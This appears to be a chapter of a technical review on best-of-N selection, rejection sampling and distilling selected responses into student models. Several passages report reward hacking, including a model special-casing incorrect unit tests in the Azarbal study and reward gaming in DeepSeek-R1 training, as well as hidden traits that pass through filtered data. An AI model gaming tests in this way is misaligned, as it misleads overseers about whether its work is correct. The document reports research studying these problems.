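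The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with GPT-3-era models. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

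$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL comes from the divergence formula in the previous section, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form from data with N up to 1,000 and then tested it with N up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. If a proxy's gain peaks at N = 64, best-of-1,024 still keeps 86% of it, and the gain disappears only at nearly 900,000 candidates. Best-of-16 gives 94% of the peak gain for a quarter of the compute. The location of the peak is usually unknown, so it is better to err towards a small N, which loses little gain and saves compute.

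Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest gain best-of-N reached grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. The formula fit slightly less closely when noise flipped a third of the labels, but it still held.

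According to their theory, this is because the gain can't exceed a limit set by the KL divergence, described in the previous section, or a similar limit set by the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Selecting harder than the preference data supports brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. More data allows a larger N, but the gain grows slowly. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. These experiments, like those of 2022, used a model instead of people to compare responses, so they don't include the errors people make.

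### When a large N hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy, meaning an ideal way of answering the prompt. With true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the generator's ordinary responses. $C$ measures how much more often the ideal policy produces its responses than the generator does, so it is large when the generator rarely produces anything good. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good response, and the second is the risk of picking an overrated one. Quadrupling N cuts the first to a quarter and doubles the second.

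The flattering letter shows why a low average error doesn't guarantee a small loss. If the reward model overrates the letter by a full point on the 0-to-1 scale and is exact everywhere else, the mean squared error is only 0.001, because the letter is so rare. The reward model would look excellent in a test on ordinary responses. Yet at N = 1,000, the second term reaches 1, the full range of the scale. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$ in some cases, so a tighter proof could not remove the term in general.

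Best-of-N does well under the stricter condition that the ideal policy makes no response much more common than the generator does. Tasks with right and wrong answers often meet this condition. If the generator is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always right can make each correct answer ten times as common, and an N a few times larger than ten is enough. The condition is much harder to meet for open-ended writing, where the generator may almost never produce the best response. Even when the condition holds, the second term remains, so there is still a limit on how large N should be.

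### Pessimism, ensembles and selection without labels

Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic remedy, in which the developer trusts a high score less when the response is rare. The method draws N candidates and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then goes through candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting, $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' law), controls how steeply that probability rises and caps how much more common any response can become. In best-of-N, that cap is N. With a cap of ten, the flattering letter can make up at most 1% of the selected data, even with a million candidates.

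In tests with 8,192 candidates per question, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models made Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, 5.6% less accurate than answering once, while pessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the researchers reported pessimism at its best setting for each task. A better reward model improved accuracy more than a better selection rule did, so pessimism is mainly useful to developers who can't tell how good their reward model is.

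An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. This helps if the models make different mistakes, because when one overrates a response, the others may not. It helps much less if they share a mistake, as models trained on the same comparisons may. If the people who made the comparisons liked flattery, every model in the ensemble will probably overrate flattering responses. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who ran one of these studies, concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it.

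*NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by the activity inside the model that processes it, without using answers or preferences. It divides a reasoning trace into blocks of 32 tokens and counts the neurons that become active for the first time in each block. A block with many new neurons suggests that the model is exploring ideas, and a block with few suggests that it is working one out. A neuron that first becomes active during exploration gets a positive weight if the model uses it in the working-out that follows, and a negative weight otherwise. The score is the share of the response's weighted activity that falls on positively weighted neurons. Learning the weights takes about 100 problems, without their answers.

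With three candidates per question, picking the highest-scoring one beat picking the lowest-scoring one for 19 of 20 model variants. For 16 of the 20, random choice fell between the two or tied with one of them. This suggests that the score carries some information about correctness. The evidence from training is thinner. Chen and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter student on the top-scoring 20% of a teacher's traces and another on the 20% with the highest total entropy, a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. The first student did better on four of five benchmarks and worse on HMMT, a mathematics competition. Three of the four wins came from competition sets of about 30 problems, where a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On AIME 2024, the scores were 13.3% and 10.0%, a difference of one answer. The fourth win was on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, where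 both students scored below the 25% expected from guessing (22.7% and 11.3%). Because there was no student trained on randomly chosen traces, the comparison can't show how much the selection itself contributed.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with generators available only through an API. Chen and colleagues warn against optimizing too hard for the score, which is only another proxy.

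### What a filter on visible content can miss

Even a perfect check of the text may not keep a teacher model's traits out of the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. For example, the developer tells a teacher that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only the responses made up entirely of properly formatted numbers. A student that starts from the same model, without the instruction, then trains on those responses. After training, it names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

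Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models with 10,000 number lists per dataset and found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is its "rank". When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

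It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves 98% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under a prompt calling it Qwen. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, showed no effect.

These results suggest that accidental transfer is fragile, at least for animal preferences in small models, but they don't show whether the same is true of larger ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. If a teacher has an unwanted trait, filtering its responses more strictly may not remove the trait from the data, so a developer also needs to test the student.

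Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a related problem with partly visible clues. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A model can pass such a test only by "reward hacking", which here means writing a special case for it. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and the model wrote them 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, used a judge to filter out any remaining hacks and checked by hand. This left 146 examples, all honest. They then removed the instruction to hack from the prompts and trained the model on these examples.

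The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as after ordinary training on nothing but hacks, though that comparison kept the instruction in the training prompts. The likely explanation is that the filter judged only the final code, while the training data also included the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one trace, it noticed that a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote the correct function.

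When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the effect went away and the student hacked less than before. Training on the same examples without the instruction also reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model tested, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Since this also happened in models other than the one that wrote the data, subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers had not yet trained a student on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. They also tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

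Removing a special instruction from the prompt before training, the step that caused the trouble, is common. STaR, for example, deletes the hint from the prompt before training on the rationale the model wrote using it. A developer can check for side effects by training a second student with the instruction left in and comparing the two students.

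## What the student model learns from selected responses

When a developer keeps the best of sixteen letters for every prompt, the student trains on only one sample per prompt from the best-of-16 distribution. How much of the improvement from selection the student learns depends on the training objective and on what it can represent.

### Fine-tuning on the best response

As Sessa and colleagues show, supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples minimizes the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution $\pi^{(N)}$ from the student's distribution $\pi$:

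$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(N)}}\left[\log \pi^{(N)}(y) - \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Researchers call the whole expression the forward divergence. Swapping the two distributions gives the backward divergence, which averages over the student's own responses.

Both divergences are zero when the student matches best-of-N exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. In the letter example, best-of-16 data contains 81% firm letters, 19% vague ones and almost no threatening ones. A student that writes threatening letters 10% of the time but keeps the other two kinds in the right proportion has a forward divergence of only 0.11 and a backward divergence of 1.6. A student that writes only firm letters has a backward divergence of 0.2, but its forward divergence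 is infinite because the data includes vague letters, which it never writes.

Most developers would prefer the second student, but fine-tuning favors the first, which covers everything in the data and may write other things too. Threatening letters add to the loss only by taking probability away from the letters in the data. Best-of-N is mainly good at removing bad responses, but fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize the student for producing them.

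The student also falls short for more ordinary reasons. It has to generalize from one response per prompt to prompts outside its training data. During training, it predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the kept response, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake can leave it continuing from text unlike any in the training data.

### BOND

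Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND (best-of-N distillation), which adds the backward divergence to the training objective. The student writes responses during training, and BOND estimates how likely best-of-N would be to select them. This requires each response's rank, which is the share of the generator's responses that score no higher. BOND estimates the rank from a sample of the generator's responses. If 12 of 16 sampled responses score no higher than the student's, its estimated rank is 0.75.

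Minimizing the backward divergence then amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the rank as the reward and a penalty of strength $1/(N-1)$ for drifting from the generator. The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the median to the top raises the reward by 0.69, while falling from the median to a rank of $1/16$ lowers it by 2.08.

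Sessa and colleagues tested the forward and backward divergences on a summarization task with N = 8, estimating ranks from 16 draws per prompt. The student trained on the forward divergence alone wrote lower-ranked summaries than the others. Training on an equal mix of the two reduced both divergences and produced summaries with about the same ranks as training on the backward divergence alone. These ranks come from the reward model used in training, so they measure how well the student imitates selection, and people might not prefer its summaries to the same extent.

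BOND can also run in repeated rounds, with the student imitating best-of-N applied to an "anchor", a copy of the model that the developer updates during training. When the anchor was updated every 1,000 steps, students imitating best-of-2 and best-of-4 kept improving in reward after those trained on best-of-4, 8 or 16 with a fixed anchor had leveled off. Both methods gave about the same reward at each level of drift from the original model.

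The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three responses per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the student. For the forward part, the student trains on the better of the anchor's two responses. For the backward part, the student's own response receives a penalty of log 16 only if it scores below both of the anchor's. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as the penalty given by the logarithm of its rank.

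The J-BOND anchor moves slightly toward the student at every step. In an experiment with Gemma 7B, moving it 2% of the way each time gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with less drift. J-BOND also reached a higher reward than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for the same amount of drift at all four penalty strengths tested. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

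In a later, less favorable comparison, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a variant of J-BOND for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model, fell from 7.86 out of 10 after the first round to 7.78 after the third. With their own method, which learns from comparisons between two sampled responses, the score rose from 7.99 to 8.20. The differences are small, and the researchers were comparing their method with their own implementation of a competing one.

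### Pairing the best response with the worst

Fine-tuning on the best of sixteen candidates leaves fifteen unused. A developer can pair the best with the worst and train on the contrast, usually with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If $y^+$ is the best response, $y^-$ the worst and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

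where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the best response gains probability relative to the worst. In the letter example, the pair would directly teach the student to avoid threats.

Choosing the extremes also makes the labels more reliable. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 16 responses are 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. A small scoring error is therefore much less likely to reverse the pair. However, a response that the reward model badly overrates will still be the chosen response.

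Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, training can reduce it while making both responses less probable, as long as the worst response's probability falls faster. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the best response counteracts this. According to Sessa and colleagues, Gui and colleagues combined this loss with fine-tuning in 2024 to imitate best-of-N.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how its developers built preference pairs to train a reward model. A judge compared the two responses in each pair four times, with their order randomized to reduce position bias. The developers averaged the four results, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall, which left 66,000 pairs.

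### Repeated rounds and online reinforcement learning

Repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning became common in 2023. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) draws several responses per prompt from the current model, fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring ones and repeats the process. Unlike STaR, which restarts from the original model each round, RAFT continues from the current one. Meta also fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N responses, and ReST-EM repeatedly selected from a model's own responses and fine-tuned on them.

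Online reinforcement learning has a similar structure. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt (16 for DeepSeek-R1). It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is correct, it gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct response more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing.

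RAFT gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore describes RAFT-type methods as a special case of reinforcement learning. The practical question is how much more the student would learn if it also trained on the wrong responses.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems with answer keys. The experiments used 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an additional model to estimate expected reward.

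| Method | Learns from wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | Not reported |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. After a few updates on the same batch, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a cap on the effect of large changes. Weighting without the cap did worse than plain RAFT.

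RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. When a model keeps writing the same solutions, there are few new ones to select for training. When they loosened the cap on probability increases for the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ performed better later in training, which supports this explanation.

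The researchers also examined why GRPO does better than REINFORCE. Most of the benefit came from dropping prompts where every response was wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Rejection sampling drops these prompts automatically because they have no correct responses to keep.

These results apply when new responses are sampled from the current model and selected at every iteration. A fixed dataset of selected responses might not work as well. The experiments also relied on answer keys, which alignment data rarely has.

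Online training has more opportunity to exploit errors when a reward model replaces the answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that prolonged training against preference-based rewards may lead to reward hacking, and shows the reward rising while performance on programming problems fell. The developers therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Because online training keeps changing the generator, best-of-N's factor-of-N limit doesn't apply, and developers rely on penalties and early stopping instead.

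### DeepSeek-R1's rejection-sampled data

DeepSeek used both approaches in sequence. It fine-tuned its base model on thousands of example conversations with reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and then used rejection sampling to build the set of about 800,000 examples mentioned earlier. It fine-tuned on these examples and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. The rejection-sampling stage added data for writing and other general tasks, because the first stage had focused on reasoning.

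DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model on the 800,000 examples, rather than the model that reinforcement learning had improved. The final model therefore learned from the first stage only through the selected text. This let DeepSeek keep the reasoning ability without the intermediate model's weights, but the dataset had to contain everything worth keeping.

DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same dataset. It reports that these models reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. A developer can reuse selected responses in this way to train any number of students without repeating the reinforcement learning.

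Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the reported 147,000 GPU hours, or 3.4%. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, this was $10,000 of $294,000. The low figure depends on the earlier reinforcement learning, since selection takes much less compute when the generator is already good at the task.

### How much a student gains from best-of-five data

Comparing students trained on selected and unselected responses is more informative than scoring the data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for general instructions, most of which have no answer key. Three teacher models responded to 250,333 instructions from real conversations. For the best-of-N dataset, each teacher wrote five candidates per instruction, and a judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded them from 1 to 10. The control dataset used a single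 response per instruction, which is equivalent to choosing a candidate at random.

Three students trained on data from each of three teachers, and the table averages scores across the nine teacher-student pairs. WildBench and AlpacaEval test how well a model responds to instructions, and a language model does the grading for all four measures.

| Measure | Single response | Best of five | Contrastive decoding |
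|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length (%) | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| MT-Bench score | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |

Selection raised the average WildBench score by 1.3 points. Scores rose in seven of the nine pairs, and the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 4.1. Since the standard error of each student's score is about 1 to 1.4 points, most of the individual differences could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, selection lowered the score in seven of the nine pairs.

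The gain is disappointingly small for five times as much generation, especially since Ichinose and colleagues adapted the judge's prompt from WildBench, which should have helped best-of-five on that test. The grading scale may be partly responsible, because when several candidates shared the highest grade, the researchers kept the first, which amounted to choosing among them at random.

Contrastive decoding changes how the teacher writes a response instead of selecting among finished ones. It runs the teacher alongside its pretrained version. At each step, it chooses the token with the largest value of

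$$\log P_{\text{post}}(v) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

where $P_{\text{post}}$ and $P_{\text{pre}}$ are the probabilities that the two versions assign to token $v$. Suppose both versions give one token a probability of 0.4, while another has 0.2 after post-training and 0.05 before. The first scores 0 and the second scores 1.39, so the method writes the second. To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens whose post-trained probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one, between 4% and 7% in the main experiments.

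Contrastive decoding is meant to emphasize what the teacher learned in post-training. Ichinose and colleagues argue that a student can't absorb the teacher's factual knowledge well from fine-tuning data, so this knowledge acts as noise when the aim is to teach instruction-following. Contrastive decoding raised the average WildBench score by 3.6 points, almost three times the gain from best-of-five. If the two versions of the teacher it compares are the same size, it takes about as much compute as generating two ordinary responses.

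The judge graded the contrastive responses about the same as ordinary ones, so selecting by its grades would have done little to favor them, even though they produced better students. This is a problem for best-of-N in general, because a selector that accurately rates responses for a reader may be poor at identifying the ones that teach a student most. The experiment didn't assess whether the responses were harmful, so their advantage may not extend to safety data. The method also requires both versions of the teacher's weights, which rules out most proprietary models.

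### Learning to write or learning to choose

A developer with limited training data could use it to train a reward model and apply best-of-N to each user's question, leaving the generator unchanged. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this with supervised fine-tuning in a simplified setting where responses are strings of $T$ zeros and ones.

If the student can represent the target function exactly, and the training responses come from that function, fine-tuning has the advantage. With $n$ training examples and constant factors left out, its expected shortfall from perfect accuracy is at most

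$$\frac{\log T}{n}$$

When only the last token counts, as with an answer key, the corresponding bound for best-of-N is

$$\frac{T \log n}{n}$$

Lengthening responses from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the first bound by half and the second tenfold. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-N depends this strongly on length in some cases. If the check covers the entire response, the best-of-N bound also grows only with the logarithm of the length. A better generator also helps best-of-N, whose bound is about 6.6 times smaller if the generator is right at least half the time on every prompt than if it is right at least a tenth of the time.

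Fine-tuning loses its advantage when the student can't represent the target. In the paper's example, the student could always produce the right final token by another route, but fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the intermediate steps, and it always gets the final token wrong. The objective gives every token the same weight, although only the last one counts. Best-of-N still has some success in such cases if the generator is right often enough and the reward model can learn to recognize correct answers.

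In another construction, the student can represent the target, but the training responses come from a different source. Fine-tuning then needs a number of examples proportional to $T$ to do better than chance, while the bound for best-of-N doesn't depend on $T$. Data filtered by an answer key may resemble this case, since responses can reach the correct answer in many different ways and still pass the filter.

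These are worst-case results for bit strings, so they can't be used to predict which method will work better on a real task. They suggest caution about training a small student on a much stronger teacher's reasoning, even if every answer is correct. The researchers expect fine-tuning to become more attractive as models become better able to represent the target, particularly for long responses. Best-of-N at deployment also has to generate N responses per query, and the comparison doesn't count that extra compute.

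### Keeping the student varied

Selection narrows the data even when every kept response is good. At N = 16, half the selected responses come from the top 4% of the generator's output. Minimizing the forward divergence trains the student to cover this narrower range, but each further round of selection narrows the range again.

Losing coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts, matters if the student will later generate candidates of its own. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. With 16 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve them all. If training makes it certain to solve 60 and unable to solve the other 40, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but its coverage falls from nearly 100% to 60%. A developer who measures only single-attempt accuracy would see an improvement, but the next round of rejection sampling would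 yield no correct responses to 40 of the problems.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this effect. After standard reinforcement learning on programming problems, the coverage of Gemma 2B on HumanEval with 16 attempts fell from 61.6% to 59.8%. Their remedy is to train for success over a whole set of attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, one version of the method multiplies the weight of its correct responses by

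$$\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

At N = 32, this weight is 0.85 for a problem with a 1% success rate, 0.13 at 10% and almost zero at 50%. Further training on a problem the model already solves half the time would barely raise its chance of solving that problem in 32 attempts, so the method gives more weight to harder problems.

Methods of this kind raised coverage on HumanEval to 67.1% with 16 attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they raised it from 60.0% to 67.0% with 32 attempts. Chow and colleagues also trained a model to work with an imperfect learned verifier. Its best-of-32 accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its single-attempt accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. It was important here to train with the same verifier that would later select the responses.

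The single-attempt score doesn't always improve. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, arrived at the same weighting formula for supervised fine-tuning and tested it with Mistral 7B on MATH. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, weighting for 64 attempts raised coverage at 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. The weighted model's coverage was lower at four attempts and slightly higher at eight. On these figures, ordinary fine-tuning is better if the student will answer users once, and weighted fine-tuning is better if it will write many candidates for the next round of training data.

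## More responses, more prompts or a stronger generator

A developer with twice the generation budget can collect more responses to existing prompts, add new prompts, or use a more capable generator. The best choice depends partly on how they measure the budget, because a method that performs better with the same number of training examples may perform worse with the same compute.

### More responses to the same questions

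Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this question with more than 500 fine-tuning runs in *When Does Generating More Help?*. They used 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level exam questions. A teacher model answered each question until it had produced 32 correct responses, and a language model checked every response against the reference answer. The researchers then trained student models on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct responses per question. The teachers were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, and the students were Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

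More responses helped every combination of teacher and student. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, the Llama student's accuracy on new mathematics questions rose from 29.3% with one response per question to 36.7% with 16, but only to 38.6% with 32.

Guo and colleagues explain the shape of this curve by treating the training data as a collection of skills, such as a way of setting up a certain kind of problem. Suppose one round of sampling, with one response to every question, has probability $q$ of including a particular skill. The chance that the skill is still missing after $r$ rounds is $(1-q)^r$. After 32 rounds, this is 3% for a skill with $q = 0.1$ and 72% for one with $q = 0.01$, so most of the missing skills are rare ones.

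The explanation assumes that a student learns a skill fully once the data includes it, and that the benefits of different skills add up. The student's shortfall after $r$ rounds is then the average of $(1-q)^r$ over all the skills that can appear, weighted by their contribution to the score. For large $r$, most of this shortfall comes from skills with $q$ below about $1/r$, because more common skills have probably appeared by then. Guo and colleagues also assume that rare skills follow a power law, so that the share of skills with $q$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$. Setting $x = 1/r$ makes the shortfall roughly proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With $A$ as the constant of proportionality and $P_\infty$ as the accuracy that the student approaches as $r$ grows, the student's accuracy is:

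$$P(r) = P_\infty - A\, r^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the remaining shortfall takes four times as many responses. The reasoning is the same as for coverage, where a wide spread of success rates makes the unsolved share of prompts fall slowly. The ceiling $P_\infty$ exists because some skills never appear in this teacher's responses to these questions, so only new questions or a different teacher can add them.

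To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the results for up to 16 responses and predicted the result for 32. The average error was 0.45 percentage points across eight combinations of teacher, student and subject. A straight line against the logarithm of $r$ had an error of 0.54 points, and using the result for 16 responses as the prediction had an error of 0.85. The formula forecasts well, but these data hardly distinguish it from a curve that, like the straight line, keeps rising without a ceiling.

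The gains from adding responses seemed to level off most clearly with the weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama student's accuracy in mathematics was 34.1% with 16 responses per question and 34.0% with 32, although the teacher scored 46.6%. Extra training may also explain part of the earlier gains, because every student made eight passes over its data. A student with 32 responses per question therefore trained on 32 times as much text as a student with one.

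### New questions at an equal number of examples

Guo and colleagues next compared training sets of equal size that drew on different numbers of questions. The largest mathematics sets had about 14,700 examples, made up of eight responses to every question, 16 responses to half of them, or 32 responses to a quarter. In physics, using all the questions was best at every size. In mathematics, using all the questions was about as good as using a quarter of them when the sets were small, and better when they were large.

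The difference was larger with a mixed set of science and engineering questions. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of questions increased to about 320,000, with one response each. Adding responses to a set of 80,000 or 160,000 questions raised accuracy only slightly.

An earlier study from the data company Scale AI, *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024), shows the same advantage on easier problems. It started with 100, 1,000 or 7,500 grade-school mathematics questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model either wrote more answers to these questions or wrote new questions and answered them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a Llama 2 7B student.

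| Starting questions | 10,000 examples: more answers | 10,000 examples: new questions | 100,000 examples: more answers | 100,000 examples: new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.8 | 40.3 | 32.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| 7,500 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

Ten thousand answers to 7,500 questions produced a much better student than ten thousand answers to 100 questions. With only 100 questions, collecting ten times as many answers didn't help.

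Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found no such advantage in a project with over 1,000 experiments on reasoning data. Each experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. For science questions, training on one answer per question gave an average score of 35.5% across eight benchmarks, while training on 16 answers per question, with a sixteenth as many questions, gave 35.7%. With duplicate questions removed beforehand, the scores were 35.0% and 36.2%. For mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second.

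The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues tested students on questions from the same collection as the training questions, so each new training question was likely to cover something in the test. Guha and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote long reasoning traces, which may differ more from one another on the same question than short solutions would.

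When good questions are scarce, a developer can build a much larger dataset by generating 16 answers per question, even if this is no better than one answer per question for datasets of the same size. For this reason, Guha and colleagues used 16 answers per question in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

The quality of the questions mattered more than their variety. In the same project, training on code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, against 36.4% for a mixture of 16 sources. Choosing questions that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length also beat choosing at random, by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

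These comparisons count the examples the developer keeps, but datasets with the same number of examples can take very different numbers of tokens to generate. Collecting 32 correct responses takes about 64 attempts at a success rate of 50% and 320 at a rate of 10%. New questions take no more compute to sample than old ones if they are equally hard, but they take more if the easy questions are already in the dataset. Guo and colleagues left out questions for which the teacher didn't produce enough correct responses, so their results provide little evidence about the hardest ones. The results also don't account for the work of finding new questions with reliable answers.

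### Letting a model write the questions

If no more real questions are available, a model can write some. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write new questions related to the existing ones. After filtering, they had about four times as many questions as they started with. With the same number of responses per question, the student trained on the new questions did better, but it also had four times as many examples. When the number of examples was equal, more responses to the original questions worked better.

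Chan and colleagues found that the choice between generating more answers and writing new questions depends on how much the developer has already generated. They counted each new question as two queries, one to write it and one to answer it. More answers worked better at first, but new questions became the better choice after 27 to 51 queries per starting question when there were 100 starting questions, and after about 17 when there were 1,000 or more.

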